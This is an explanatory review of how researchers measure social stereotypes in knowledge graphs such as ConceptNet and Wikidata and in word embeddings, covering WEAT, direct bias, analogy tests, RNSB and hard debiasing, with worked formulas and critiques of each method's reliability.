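Mehrabi and colleagues were the first to study bias in two large commonsense resources, ConceptNet and GenericsKB. They took 321 words for groups from StereoSet, a test of stereotypes in language models, and added eight that were missing, such as "Armenian". The resulting 329 words cover origin, gender, religion and profession. More than 100,000 triples in ConceptNet 5.7 contained one of these words, and about 30,000 sentences in GenericsKB-Best had one as their topic.

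A program turned each triple into a sentence, so (American, IsA, citizen_of_America) became "American is a citizen of America". Two classifiers then labelled every sentence positive, negative or neutral. One, VADER, uses hand-written rules to measure sentiment, the emotional tone of the words. The other, a version of the language model BERT, was trained to label regard, meaning how a sentence presents the group it mentions. The researchers masked the group's name before classification, because a classifier that had learned to treat "muslim" as a negative word would otherwise have made harmless sentences look prejudiced.

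They define two kinds of harm. Overgeneralization is the percentage of statements about a group that are positive or negative. If S_t is the set of statements about group t, and S_t⁻ and S_t⁺ are the negative and positive ones, then

O⁻(t) = 100 × |S_t⁻| / |S_t|

O⁺(t) = 100 × |S_t⁺| / |S_t|

A high O⁻ counts as prejudice and a high O⁺ as favouritism. If a graph has 200 statements about lawyers and the classifier labels 10 of them negative, O⁻ is 5.

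Disparity is how much groups differ, measured as a variance. One version uses the number of statements about each group, and the other uses the overgeneralization scores:

D_R = average over all groups of (|S_t| − mean of |S_t|)²

D_O = average over all groups of (O(t) − mean of O(t))²

In ConceptNet, 4.5% of the statements were positive or negative when measured by sentiment, and 3.4% when measured by regard. In GenericsKB, the figures were 36.5% and 38.6%. Statements about "CEO" leaned positive and those about "politician" leaned negative, while "psychologist" had high percentages of both. Among religious terms, statements about "muslim" and "sharia" leaned negative, and those about "christian" were mixed.

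The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of negative regard across groups was about 3 percentage points in ConceptNet and 15 in GenericsKB. The number of statements per group had a standard deviation of about 380 in ConceptNet, where the average was around 300, and about 490 in GenericsKB, where the average was only around 90. Many groups in GenericsKB must therefore have had very few sentences. This makes its most extreme scores, including its highest negative regard score of 100%, less informative, because a group with a single sentence can only score 0 or 100%.

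### How much do the percentages mean?

To check the classifiers, Mehrabi and colleagues had crowdworkers label about 1,000 statements from ConceptNet and more than 500 from GenericsKB, with three workers per statement. The workers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.38 for ConceptNet and 0.50 for GenericsKB on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Against these labels, the regard classifier was right about 75% of the time on ConceptNet and 61% on GenericsKB. It did poorly on prejudice, however. On ConceptNet, people considered only about a third of the statements it flagged as prejudiced to be so (a precision of 0.34), but it flagged 70% of the statements that people considered prejudiced (a recall of 0.70).

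Recall divided by precision gives the number of statements a classifier flags for every statement that people considered prejudiced, because flagged statements × precision and prejudiced statements × recall both equal the number of correct flags. The classifier counts too many statements if this ratio is above 1 and too few if it is below 1.

| Resource | Classifier | Precision for prejudice | Recall for prejudice | Flags per prejudiced statement |
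|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | regard | 0.34 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| ConceptNet | sentiment | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| GenericsKB | regard | 0.33 | 0.81 | 2.4 |
| GenericsKB | sentiment | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.8 |

In the ConceptNet sample, the regard classifier counted twice as many prejudiced statements as people did, and the sentiment classifier counted half as many. The two classifiers' overall percentages for ConceptNet look similar partly because each combines positive and negative labels.

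The researchers made sure the sample contained a good number of prejudiced, favourable and neutral statements, so the headline figures can't be corrected by simply halving or doubling them. Precision depends on that mix. Suppose a classifier finds 70% of prejudiced statements and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If 10% of all statements are prejudiced, about 80% of its flags are correct, but if only 1% are prejudiced, about 26% are correct. Neutral statements are probably much more common in ConceptNet as a whole than in the sample, so precision across ConceptNet could be even lower than 0.34.

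The method can flag statements that are not stereotypes. The negative phrases linked to "british" include "barking mad", "actual bodily harm" and "accident and emergency". These are British expressions, and the links are probably dictionary labels for British usage, not claims about British people. Yet the paper presents "british" as an example of extreme overgeneralization. "Cervical cancer" appears among the negative phrases for "female", although that link is a medical fact. The method can also miss stereotypes. "Women cook" is neutral in tone, so neither classifier is likely to flag it.

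GenericsKB probably does contain a larger share of prejudiced and flattering statements than ConceptNet. Even if two thirds of its regard labels were wrong, about 13% of its sentences would still count as prejudiced or flattering, several times ConceptNet's 3.4% with every label there assumed correct. But part of the elevenfold gap comes from the format. Many ConceptNet triples are word relations such as synonyms, which are neutral almost by definition and lower its percentage, whereas every GenericsKB entry is a full sentence that makes a claim.

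The audit is good evidence that both resources contain stereotypes, because anyone can read the examples, but much weaker evidence of how many there are. The comparisons between groups also call for caution, since a group's score can depend on dictionary labels or a handful of sentences.

### From the graph to generated statements

COMeT, released in 2019, is a language model that extends a knowledge graph by generating likely objects for a given subject and relation. Its developers took GPT, an early model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on ConceptNet triples. Mehrabi and colleagues entered each of the 329 groups with all 34 relations and kept the top ten answers for each pair, which gave about 112,000 statements. These included (muslim, Causes, terrorism), (mexican, Causes, poverty) and (economist, HasProperty, sexist).

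Measured by regard, an average of 78% of COMeT's statements about a group were neutral, compared with 96% in ConceptNet. About a quarter of COMeT's statements about religious groups were negative. People also labelled about 1,000 of the statements and considered only 56% neutral. These all came from three relations likely to produce claims about a group: CapableOf, Causes and HasProperty.

The statements in ConceptNet and those generated by COMeT aren't directly comparable, so they don't establish that COMeT made ConceptNet's stereotypes worse. Volunteers added what came to mind to ConceptNet, and perhaps nobody entered anything that Mexicans "cause". In the test, COMeT had to give ten answers to that question, and there are few neutral ones. Some associations may also come from the text on which GPT was first trained. When the researchers removed non-neutral triples from the training data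 and retrained COMeT, the share of neutral statements rose only from 78.2% to 78.6%, which suggests that the removed triples were not the main source of the non-neutral ones.

The second test used a story generator from 2020, a version of GPT-2 trained further on sentences made from ConceptNet and ATOMIC. The researchers wrote 30 templates, such as "People are discussing about XYZ", and filled them with group names to make about 3,000 prompts. For some religious groups, up to 60% of the generated sentences were negative. A prompt about Hindus led to a story whose narrator tried to convince people that Hinduism was wrong, while one about Germans produced praise for their skills. The researchers didn't run the same prompts through GPT-2 without the extra training, so it's unclear whether the stereotypes came from the graphs.

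### Vectors learned from triples

Graphs can also pass on stereotypes through embeddings. ConceptNet Numberbatch, for example, combines word vectors from text with the graph through a process called retrofitting. Speer and colleagues look for new vectors q that stay close to the original vectors q̂ and also to their neighbours in the graph, by minimising

Σᵢ [ αᵢ ‖qᵢ − q̂ᵢ‖² + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² ]

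The weights αᵢ and βᵢⱼ set how strongly the original vector and each neighbour pull on the new vector. Suppose "lawyer" had "dishonest" as its only neighbour, the weights were equal, and the vector for "dishonest" stayed fixed. The new vector for "lawyer" would then lie halfway between its old position and "dishonest". Real words have many neighbours, so a single triple matters less. But the formula has no term for the type of relation, so a vague RelatedTo link can pull two words together just as a definite claim would.

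Other methods do use the relation, and researchers have mostly tested them for bias on graphs of named people and things. The best known of these graphs is Wikidata, the fact database connected to Wikipedia. About 70% of the people in it are men and 20% are women, according to figures from 2022 that Kraft and Usbeck cite. In a knowledge graph embedding, every entity and every relation has a vector, and a scoring function estimates how likely a triple is to be true. One simple method, TransE, adds the vectors of the subject and the relation and compares the result with the object. With a dot product for the comparison, the score is

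score(person, has_profession, nurse) = (person + has_profession) · nurse

Training raises the scores of triples in the graph and lowers those of random ones. The model can then suggest missing facts, a task called link prediction.

Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, point out that the usual distance tests for word embeddings don't suit knowledge graph embeddings. A person's vector may be closer to "nurse" than to "doctor", but the model adds the relation vector before comparing, which can reverse the order. They first tried comparing the profession scores of Barack and Michelle Obama, but the results depended too much on the particular couple. The comparison put "military commander" among the 20 most female professions, although Wikidata listed 1,077 male commanders and no women.

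Their solution was to change a person's vector slightly so that the model considers the person more male, and then see which professions become more likely. Let m be the person's score for "male" minus the score for "female". The new vector is

person′ = person + α × (gradient of m)

where α is a small step, here 0.01, and the gradient is the direction in which m rises fastest. The bias of a profession is the average change in its score over all the people in the graph.

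For TransE, this can be worked out by hand. The gradient of m is simply male − female, so the change in a profession's score is

α × (male − female) · profession

The person's vector cancels out, so the result is the same for every person. It is the knowledge graph equivalent of w · (he − she), which measures how much more strongly a word is associated with "he" than with "she" in a word embedding. With more complicated scoring functions, the relation vectors don't cancel so neatly.

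In the Wikidata embedding, "banker" and "engineer" were among the most male professions, and "nurse" and "homekeeper" among the most female. The scores largely followed the ratio of men to women in each profession. However, "banker" scored as more male than "priest" (0.121 against 0.089), although Wikidata had 24 men for every woman among bankers and 81 among priests. Connections elsewhere in the graph must also affect the vectors, but Fisher and colleagues could not identify which ones. They warn that a fact-checking program using such scores would be less likely to accept that a woman is a politician.

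*Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs* (Keidar, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) used several bias measures to find biased relations automatically, because people who choose relations by hand may overlook some. Kraft and Usbeck report that it also found that Fisher and colleagues' bias scores don't compare well between different types of embedding.

In *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, Das, Soni and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately embeddings predict people's occupations. They built separate graphs for people from 21 places, most of them countries. For each occupation, they hid the link for half of the people who had it and trained embeddings with four methods. A classifier then predicted from the vectors whether a person had the occupation. The researchers call an occupation "male-biased" if the classifier recognises the men in it more reliably than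 the women, whether or not the occupation has more men.

Averaged over all occupations and places, the differences were modest. With TransE, the classifier recognised 90% of men and 86% of women. The largest gap, 90% to 81%, was with a newer method called GeKC, and one of the other methods had no gap. Results for individual occupations varied by place. Those for engineers and economists were male-biased in France, Germany and Spain, and those for volleyball players were female-biased.

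Das and colleagues then grouped the places by how many occupations fell into each category and concluded that the groups reflect the division between the Global North and the Global South. The fit is loose, since GeKC put Russia and Spain in the southern group for gender, and all four methods put New Zealand with Mexico and South Korea. Differences in the amount of data may explain part of the pattern, because the method adds up occupations and Wikidata covers far more of them for the United States or Germany than for Israel or the Arabian Peninsula. An occupation needed only two men and two women to be included, so one or two people could determine whether it leaned toward men or women.

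The paper also suggests that women in the Global South tend towards "soft" jobs, because occupations such as diplomat and businessperson were female-biased there. The measure can't support this, because it shows that the classifier recognised female diplomats better than male ones, which could be true even if nearly all the diplomats were men.

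## How are stereotypes in word embeddings measured, and how reliable are the measures?

Word embeddings contain only numbers, not readable statements like those in a knowledge graph, so researchers measure their stereotypes indirectly. They compare the vectors of words for groups with the vectors of words for jobs, traits or values. The best-known measures date from 2016 to 2019. Each combines many comparisons into one score, which can change a great deal depending on which words are compared.

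### Leaning along the gender direction

Direct bias is how far supposedly neutral words lean along the gender direction, the line along which pairs such as "he" and "she" differ most. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, extracted this direction, g, from ten such pairs. For a set N of words that ought to be neutral, they defined

DirectBias = average over all w in N of |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

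The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. Suppose "nurse" has a cosine of 0.3 with the gender direction, "engineer" −0.2 and "clerk" 0.1. With c = 1, the direct bias is the average of their absolute values, which is 0.2. With c = 0, every word with a nonzero cosine counts as 1.

For 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, the direct bias with c = 1 was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupations lean substantially toward one gender, but the number is hard to interpret. Random directions in 300 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, so 0.08 is less than twice the value expected for words unrelated to gender. The average can also be low even when a few words lean strongly.

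The order of the occupations is better evidence. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male end. Ten American crowdworkers rated how stereotyped each occupation was, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the embedding's order. A GloVe embedding trained on web pages gave a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

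Gender can also affect how close two gender-neutral words are to each other. In the Google News vectors, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football". To estimate how much of this similarity comes from gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from both vectors, scaled them back to length 1 and calculated what share of the original similarity disappeared. For "receptionist" and "softball", it was 67%. The score is zero for any two words with no gender component, so it can't detect stereotyped groupings among such words.

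### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to study associations that people may be unwilling or unable to report. Participants pair categories, such as flowers with pleasant words, and respond faster when the two seem to belong together. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced a counterpart for embeddings, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time.

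The test needs two equally large sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association score of a single word w is

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size compares the two target sets:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all target words)

In a hypothetical example, X is "programmer" and "engineer", Y is "nurse" and "librarian", A is a set of male words and B is a set of female words. The association scores are 0.10 and 0.06 for X, and −0.02 and −0.06 for Y. The averages are 0.08 and −0.04, so the gap is 0.12. All four scores have an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of √0.004, or about 0.063. The effect size is 0.12 / 0.063, or about 1.9.

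The effect size reaches its maximum of 2 when all the words in X have one score and all the words in Y have another, because the standard deviation is then exactly half the gap between the two scores. The size of the gap makes no difference. If all four scores in the example were a hundred times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.9.

This calculation uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of words. Brunet and colleagues use the sample version, which divides by one less than that and gives 1.64 here. With 16 target words, the two versions differ by only about 3%.

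A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. It divides the same target words into two equal sets in every possible way, and p is the share of these splits in which the difference between the sets is at least as large as the one observed. The four words here can be split in six ways, and the differences between the summed scores are 0.24, 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.24. The observed split has the largest difference, so p = 1/6. Four words can't give a lower p, even with the maximum effect size. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 splits, so p can fall below 0.0001.

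Caliskan and colleagues write that the test counts differences equal to or greater than the observed one, but their formula counts only greater ones. In this example, the formula gives p = 0, which looks like overwhelming evidence even though it comes from only four words.

### Ten tests on one embedding

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten WEATs on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Eight copied human IATs, including their word lists. The career and family test used eight male names, such as John, Paul and Mike, and eight female names, such as Amy, Joan and Lisa, as target words. Its attribute words included "executive", "salary" and "office" for career and "home", "parents" and "wedding" for family. Tests with flowers, insects, instruments and weapons served as a check on uncontroversial associations.

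The other two tests used names from a field experiment on hiring by Bertrand and Mullainathan. They sent nearly 5,000 identical résumés and found that applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview.

| Targets (X / Y) | Attributes (A / B) | Human effect size | Embedding effect size | Embedding p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ |
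| Instruments / weapons | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ |
| European American / African American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Names from the hiring study | pleasant / unpleasant (25 words each) | – | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Names from the hiring study | pleasant / unpleasant (8 words each) | – | 1.28 | 10⁻³ |
| Male / female names | career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |
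| Maths / arts | male / female words | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Science / arts | male / female words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 10⁻² |
| Mental / physical disease | temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 10⁻² |
| Young / old people's names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | 10⁻² |

All ten associations went in the expected direction. Caliskan and colleagues noted in a 2016 preprint of the paper that repeating the tests on the Google News word2vec vectors also gave large and statistically significant effects throughout. Agreement across so many tests is strong evidence that embeddings absorb the associations that psychologists find in people.

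Caliskan and colleagues warn against directly comparing effect sizes for embeddings and people. For career and family, the embedding scored 1.81 and people scored 0.72, but the human figure divides by the variation in people's response times, while the embedding's figure divides by the variation among 16 names. The gap therefore does not mean that the embedding is more than twice as biased as people.

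They also checked the embedding against employment statistics. They scored 50 occupations one at a time, using the same difference in average cosines but dividing it by the standard deviation across the attribute words. The scores correlated at 0.90 with women's share of each occupation in the United States in 2015, so they explained about 81% of the variation. Garg and colleagues found a weaker match, but they used a different embedding, list of occupations and scale. A similar test on first names that both men and women use gave a correlation of 0.84 with 1990 census figures.

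### What a large effect size can hide

Young and old names are both closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, and the test result shows only that this association is stronger for the young names. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, reanalysed the ten tests by checking separately whether each target set was closer to A or to B. Only the tests of flowers and insects and of instruments and weapons showed the pattern people usually imagine, with each set significantly closer to a different attribute. None of the tests of social bias showed this pattern. For instance, female names were associated with family, but male names were not significantly closer to career than to family.

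The differences can also be tiny. In the test of maths and arts, the average cosine between maths words and male words was 0.10, compared with 0.09 for female words. For arts words, it was 0.23 with male words and 0.24 with female words. These gaps of 0.01 produced an effect size above 1.

African American names had average cosines between −0.01 and 0.02 with every set of attributes. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that these names appeared too rarely in the training text for the embedding to learn much about them. The large effects in these tests may therefore come more from pleasant associations with European American names than from hostile ones with African American names. A program that used the vectors could still treat the two groups differently.

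Failing to find an association in this reanalysis is only weak evidence that none exists. The separate tests shuffle the attribute words, and with eight words in each set, they can easily miss a moderate association.

Effect sizes can be especially misleading when researchers compare them over time. Wolfe and colleagues ran the maths and arts test on embeddings trained on books from successive decades. From the 1940s onwards, neither maths nor arts was significantly closer to one gender than to the other. Yet the effect size fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s, which could be misread as a stereotype returning after a long decline.

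### Word frequency and the problem with cosines

Cosine similarity ignores the length of vectors, which is usually an advantage. But in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) showed that ignoring length can distort WEAT, because a vector's length depends partly on how often the word occurs. For example, if "door" has a vector of length 1 and a dot product of 2 with both "he" and "she", it has no gender association in the idealised word2vec calculation. But if "he" has length 4 and "she" has length 5, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, and WEAT gives "door" a male lean of 0.1.

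The distortion disappears if the attribute words are equally common. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this is roughly true of pairs such as "man" and "woman", but it may not be true of lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Frequency may also affect direct bias. *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Dawkins, 2021) describes a later correction method designed because frequency information distorts the gender direction itself.

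Ethayarajh and colleagues also showed how to get almost any result from WEAT by using only one word per set. The effect size is then always 2 or −2, whatever the words. For example, "door" scores as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they are "man" and "woman". This shows how badly a careless test can go wrong, but not that Caliskan and colleagues' tests did, since they used at least six words per set.

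The paper reports both results for "door" as highly significant, with p = 0.0, but this value comes from the same error in the formula. Two target words can be split in only two ways, so p is 1/2 when the observed split is counted. Even a correctly calculated p-value can't show whether an association rests on thousands of sentences or a handful, because the test shuffles the words but treats the embedding as fixed.

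As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association. For one pair of words x and y, such as "woman" and "man", it is

w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

This measures how far w leans along the line between the two words, without dividing by the lengths of the individual vectors. In the idealised case, it is proportional to log[ P(w | x) / P(w | y) ], which word2vec learns from the text. Researchers can therefore calculate how strongly a word leans in the text and compare this with its lean in the embedding.

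They did this for word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. The average size of the lean for 200 randomly chosen neutral words barely changed, from 0.125 in the text to 0.119 in the embedding. For 68 stereotyped words, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. "Nurse" went from −0.19 to −1.05, where negative means female, but "doctor" became more neutral. The exact amounts are uncertain because the researchers had to estimate the constants that put text and embedding on the same scale. But a wrong constant would have scaled both groups alike, so it can't explain why the average rose only for the stereotyped words.

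On this evidence, word2vec strengthened gender stereotypes relative to its training text. This is probably because "nurse" shares neighbours with female words, which adds to the effect of direct co-occurrence.

### Which words go on the lists?

Every measure so far depends on lists of seed words that stand for a group or an idea. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected the lists used in earlier work and tested them on three collections of English text. It found that the seeds can contain social biases and linguistic quirks of their own, which affect the measurement. Researchers often reuse lists from other settings, with little guidance on how to choose them. According to *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), which set out to reproduce this work, *Bad Seeds* claims that measurements can be unstable because of the order and pairing of the seeds, the selection of words and how similar they are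 in meaning.

The lists in Caliskan and colleagues' tests show how this can happen. The science words include "Einstein" and the arts words include "Shakespeare", both names of famous men. The career test represents women and men by first names, which also carry information about age, class and ethnicity, while the science test uses words such as "sister" and "he". Using the same names and embedding, the reanalysis by Wolfe and colleagues found that the European American names from the hiring study were significantly closer to pleasant words with the eight-word lists but not with the 25-word lists.

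Pairs of gender words also differ in how accurately they capture gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowdworkers for words that are female or male by definition, then tested how well each pair sorted them. "Herself" and "himself" sorted 93% correctly, but "Mary" and "John" only 75%. The words "female" and "male" both lay on the female side of the gender direction. The researchers could only guess why, but one reason might be that writers tend to specify "male" in phrases like "male nurse".

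A result from a single word list is therefore weak evidence for a claim about an embedding. The result is more convincing if it holds when researchers replace some of the words, which they can check in seconds once they have the vectors.

### The trouble with analogies

The most famous evidence of stereotypes in embeddings is also some of the least reliable. To complete "man is to king as woman is to ...", a program searches the vocabulary for the word d with the highest value of

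cos(d, woman) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, king)

In the Google News vectors, the analogy method completes "man is to king as woman is to ..." with "queen". It also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker", the example in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard programs for solving analogies never return one of the three words in the question. Given "he is to doctor as she is to ...", the program cannot answer "doctor", so it picks "nurse" instead. When Nissim and colleagues removed this restriction, the answer was "doctor", and the answer for "computer programmer" became "computer programmer".

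However, these new answers don't show that the embedding is unbiased. Without the restriction, "man is to king as woman is to ..." gives "king". Removing the restriction cut accuracy on a standard set of analogies from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program repeated the second word of the question. The step from "man" to "woman" is usually too short to reach a different word, whether or not the embedding contains a stereotype. An analogy therefore shows which other word is nearest in a given direction, but not how strong the association is.

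Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly used a different procedure, which generates whole pairs. It looks for words x and y that are within a set distance of each other and for which x − y points in nearly the same direction as "she" minus "he". Ten crowdworkers then judged 150 pairs. At least half of them saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", and at least half considered 72 pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king". In *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2016), a shorter paper by the same researchers, workers judged 1,000 pairs. They called the pair stereotyped in 21% of their judgements and nonsensical in 32%.

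This procedure leaves less room for leading questions, but its answers depend on its settings. Nissim and colleagues used it to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to ..." and got "midwife" with the original settings, "nurse" with a slightly smaller distance limit, and "doctors" with a smaller one still. With the full vocabulary, they got "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th in frequency and so was excluded from the original study's vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words. That answer may not concern the doctor's gender, since a gynecologist is a doctor who treats women.

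Researchers can also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues examined a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues that gave "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" as evidence of racial bias. The program had actually paired "caucasian" with "criminal" and "black" with "police". Manzini and colleagues corrected this in later versions, but when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce one of the new examples, the reported word, "warzone", ranked 7,172nd on average. Nissim and colleagues don't deny that embeddings contain stereotypes, but they recommend that anyone who reports an answer from further down the list also show the ones above it.

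### Asking a classifier

WEAT compares two groups at a time, which is awkward for nationalities or religions. In *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings* (2019), Sweeney and Najafian proposed a measure that handles any number of groups. They trained a simple classifier on the vectors of words that people had labelled positive or negative. They gave it the vectors of identity terms, such as "Mexican" or "Scottish", and recorded the probability it assigned to each being negative. These terms have no positive or negative meaning of their own, so in a fair embedding the probabilities should be equal. Robyn Speer's experiment with restaurant reviews used much the same method.

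To get a single score, they divide each probability by the sum of all of them, which gives shares p₁ to pₜ for t terms. The score, called Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these shares and equal ones:

RNSB = Σᵢ pᵢ × log(t × pᵢ)

It is zero when all the shares are equal and rises as negative sentiment becomes concentrated on a few groups. For three groups with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.6 × ln 1.8 + 0.3 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.3, or about 0.20.

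| Terms | GloVe | word2vec | ConceptNet vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| National origin | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Religion | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The score's advantage over WEAT is that it describes something a program might do. However, dividing by the sum discards the overall level of the probabilities. Probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 give the same score as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, although the first classifier would hardly ever call any of the groups negative. If a classifier gave every religion a 90% probability of being negative, the score would be zero, the best possible score. The individual probabilities are more informative than the score. The measure also covers only negative sentiment, so it would miss a link between women and housework unless the classifier treated it as unpleasant.

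### Which measures do researchers still use?

WEAT has stayed in use longer than most of the alternatives its critics proposed. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) calls it "arguably the most popular benchmark" for bias in word embeddings and uses it alongside pointwise mutual information, which is calculated directly from word counts and so provides a check that doesn't depend on the geometry of the vectors.

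WEAT is popular partly because social scientists can use the stereotypes an embedding inherits from text to study the people who wrote it. Researchers cannot give an IAT to eighteenth-century newspaper readers, but they can train an embedding on the newspapers. Wolfe and colleagues list studies that used WEAT or close relatives on such newspapers, fifty years of English song lyrics and Indian divorce proceedings. The test is also quick to run, and its link to the IAT lets researchers compare their findings with decades of psychology research. Some researchers prefer plain differences in cosine similarity, which show more clearly when only one of two groups has a strong association.

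The case for WEAT is weaker for engineers, who have a different purpose. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) traces how researchers first used WEAT to show that embeddings contain human associations and later, by "a somewhat muddy logical journey", to predict bias. Dawkins found that none of five other embedding measures, including direct bias, predicted the particular error she studied in a language system. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) reports that there is also no agreed standard for what evidence a new measure needs before others should trust it. Researchers have justified their measures with a mixture of intuition, experiments and theory, so "less bias" can mean quite different things in two papers.

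## Can a stereotype be removed by deleting one direction from the embedding?

Deleting one direction removes a stereotype only partly. Without the gender direction, words such as "nurse" and "engineer" no longer lean towards "she" or "he", but most of their neighbours stay the same. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed this method, now called hard debiasing, in their 2016 paper on direct bias. It finds the gender direction, sets aside the words that should keep their gender, and deletes the direction from all the others. It then adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both words are equally distant from each gender-neutral word.

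### Finding the gender direction

A single pair of words would give an unreliable direction. "Man" can also mean people in general or be a verb, as in "man the station", so "man" minus "woman" mixes gender with other differences. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male.

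They combined them with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the directions along which data vary most. For a pair of words x and y with midpoint μ, it uses the offsets x − μ and y − μ, and adds them up over all pairs in a matrix:

C = Σ ½ [ (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ + (y − μ)(y − μ)ᵀ ]

Each offset is half of x − y, pointing one way or the other, so this simplifies to

C = ¼ Σ (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ

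The gender direction is the first principal component, the unit vector g that maximizes the sum of (g · (x − y))² over all pairs. The second component maximizes the same sum among unit vectors perpendicular to the first, and so on.

Suppose there were only two pairs, with differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). The squares add up to 4 + 4 = 8 along the first axis and 1 + 1 = 2 along the second, so the first axis is the first component and holds 8/10, or 80%, of the variance. Both differences have the same value on that axis and opposite values on the other, so PCA has separated what the pairs share from what is specific to each.

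Responsibly's *Demo*, a public notebook for a Python toolkit that audits embeddings, repeats the calculation with Bolukbasi and colleagues' method. The first component accounts for 60.5% of the variance in the ten pair differences in the Google News word2vec vectors and 53.1% in a set of fastText vectors. The second accounts for 12.7% and 18.4%, respectively. If the ten differences pointed in unrelated directions, each component would account for roughly a tenth of the variance, so the pairs have something in common.

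A dominant first component doesn't prove that what the word pairs have in common is the intended concept. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) found that shuffling the words so that they no longer form natural pairs usually spreads the variance more evenly over the components. In a few cases, though, the first component explained a larger share of the variance for the shuffled pairs than for the natural ones.

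### Which words should keep their gender?

"Queen" is female by definition, and an embedding that lost this information would be less useful. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore needed a list of such words to exempt from the deletion. They started with 26,377 common words and phrases, picked out those whose dictionary definitions contained words like "female" or "husband", and went through the results by hand. When in doubt, they treated a word as neutral. They left out "vest", for example, because anyone can wear one. The final list had 218 words.

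The full Google News embedding has three million entries, too many to check by hand, so they trained a linear classifier on the short list and used it to label the rest. This produced 6,449 exempt words. The classifier was over 99% accurate in tests, but a classifier that labeled every word neutral would also have scored over 99%, because only 0.8% of the test words were on the list. Its F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.63.

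Mistakes at this stage affect the result. In Responsibly's rerun, "teenager" kept its lean because the classifier had wrongly labelled it as gendered. Ethayarajh and colleagues found "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" on the exempt list and reported that "godfather" was missing. But "godfather" is among the 218 words that Bolukbasi and colleagues printed, so the two groups may have used different versions of the list.

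Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that, among strongly gendered analogies, hard debiasing with the 2016 list preserved 80.0% of the stereotyped ones and only 16.5% of the appropriate ones, the reverse of the intended effect. A stereotyped pair can survive only if at least one of its words is exempt from debiasing. For example, "housewife" is on the list of exempt words, so "housewife" and "shopkeeper" can still differ in gender.

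Their alternative calculates one direction from pairs like "man" and "woman" and another from stereotyped pairs like "doctor" and "midwife". It neutralizes a word only if the word aligns more with the second direction, so it needs no list. This preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones. The comparison probably overstates the new rule's advantage, because the second direction was calculated from the same kind of analogies that the test used. It still shows that the choice of which words to neutralize can matter as much as the deletion itself.

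### Neutralizing and equalizing

For every word that isn't exempt, the method subtracts the part of its vector that lies along g, then scales what is left back to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

Bolukbasi and colleagues call this step "neutralize". Afterwards w · g is zero, so the word has no component along the gender direction. But the word could still be closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because the two differ in more than gender. People write about grandmothers babysitting, and "grandfather" is also a verb for exempting someone from a new regulation.

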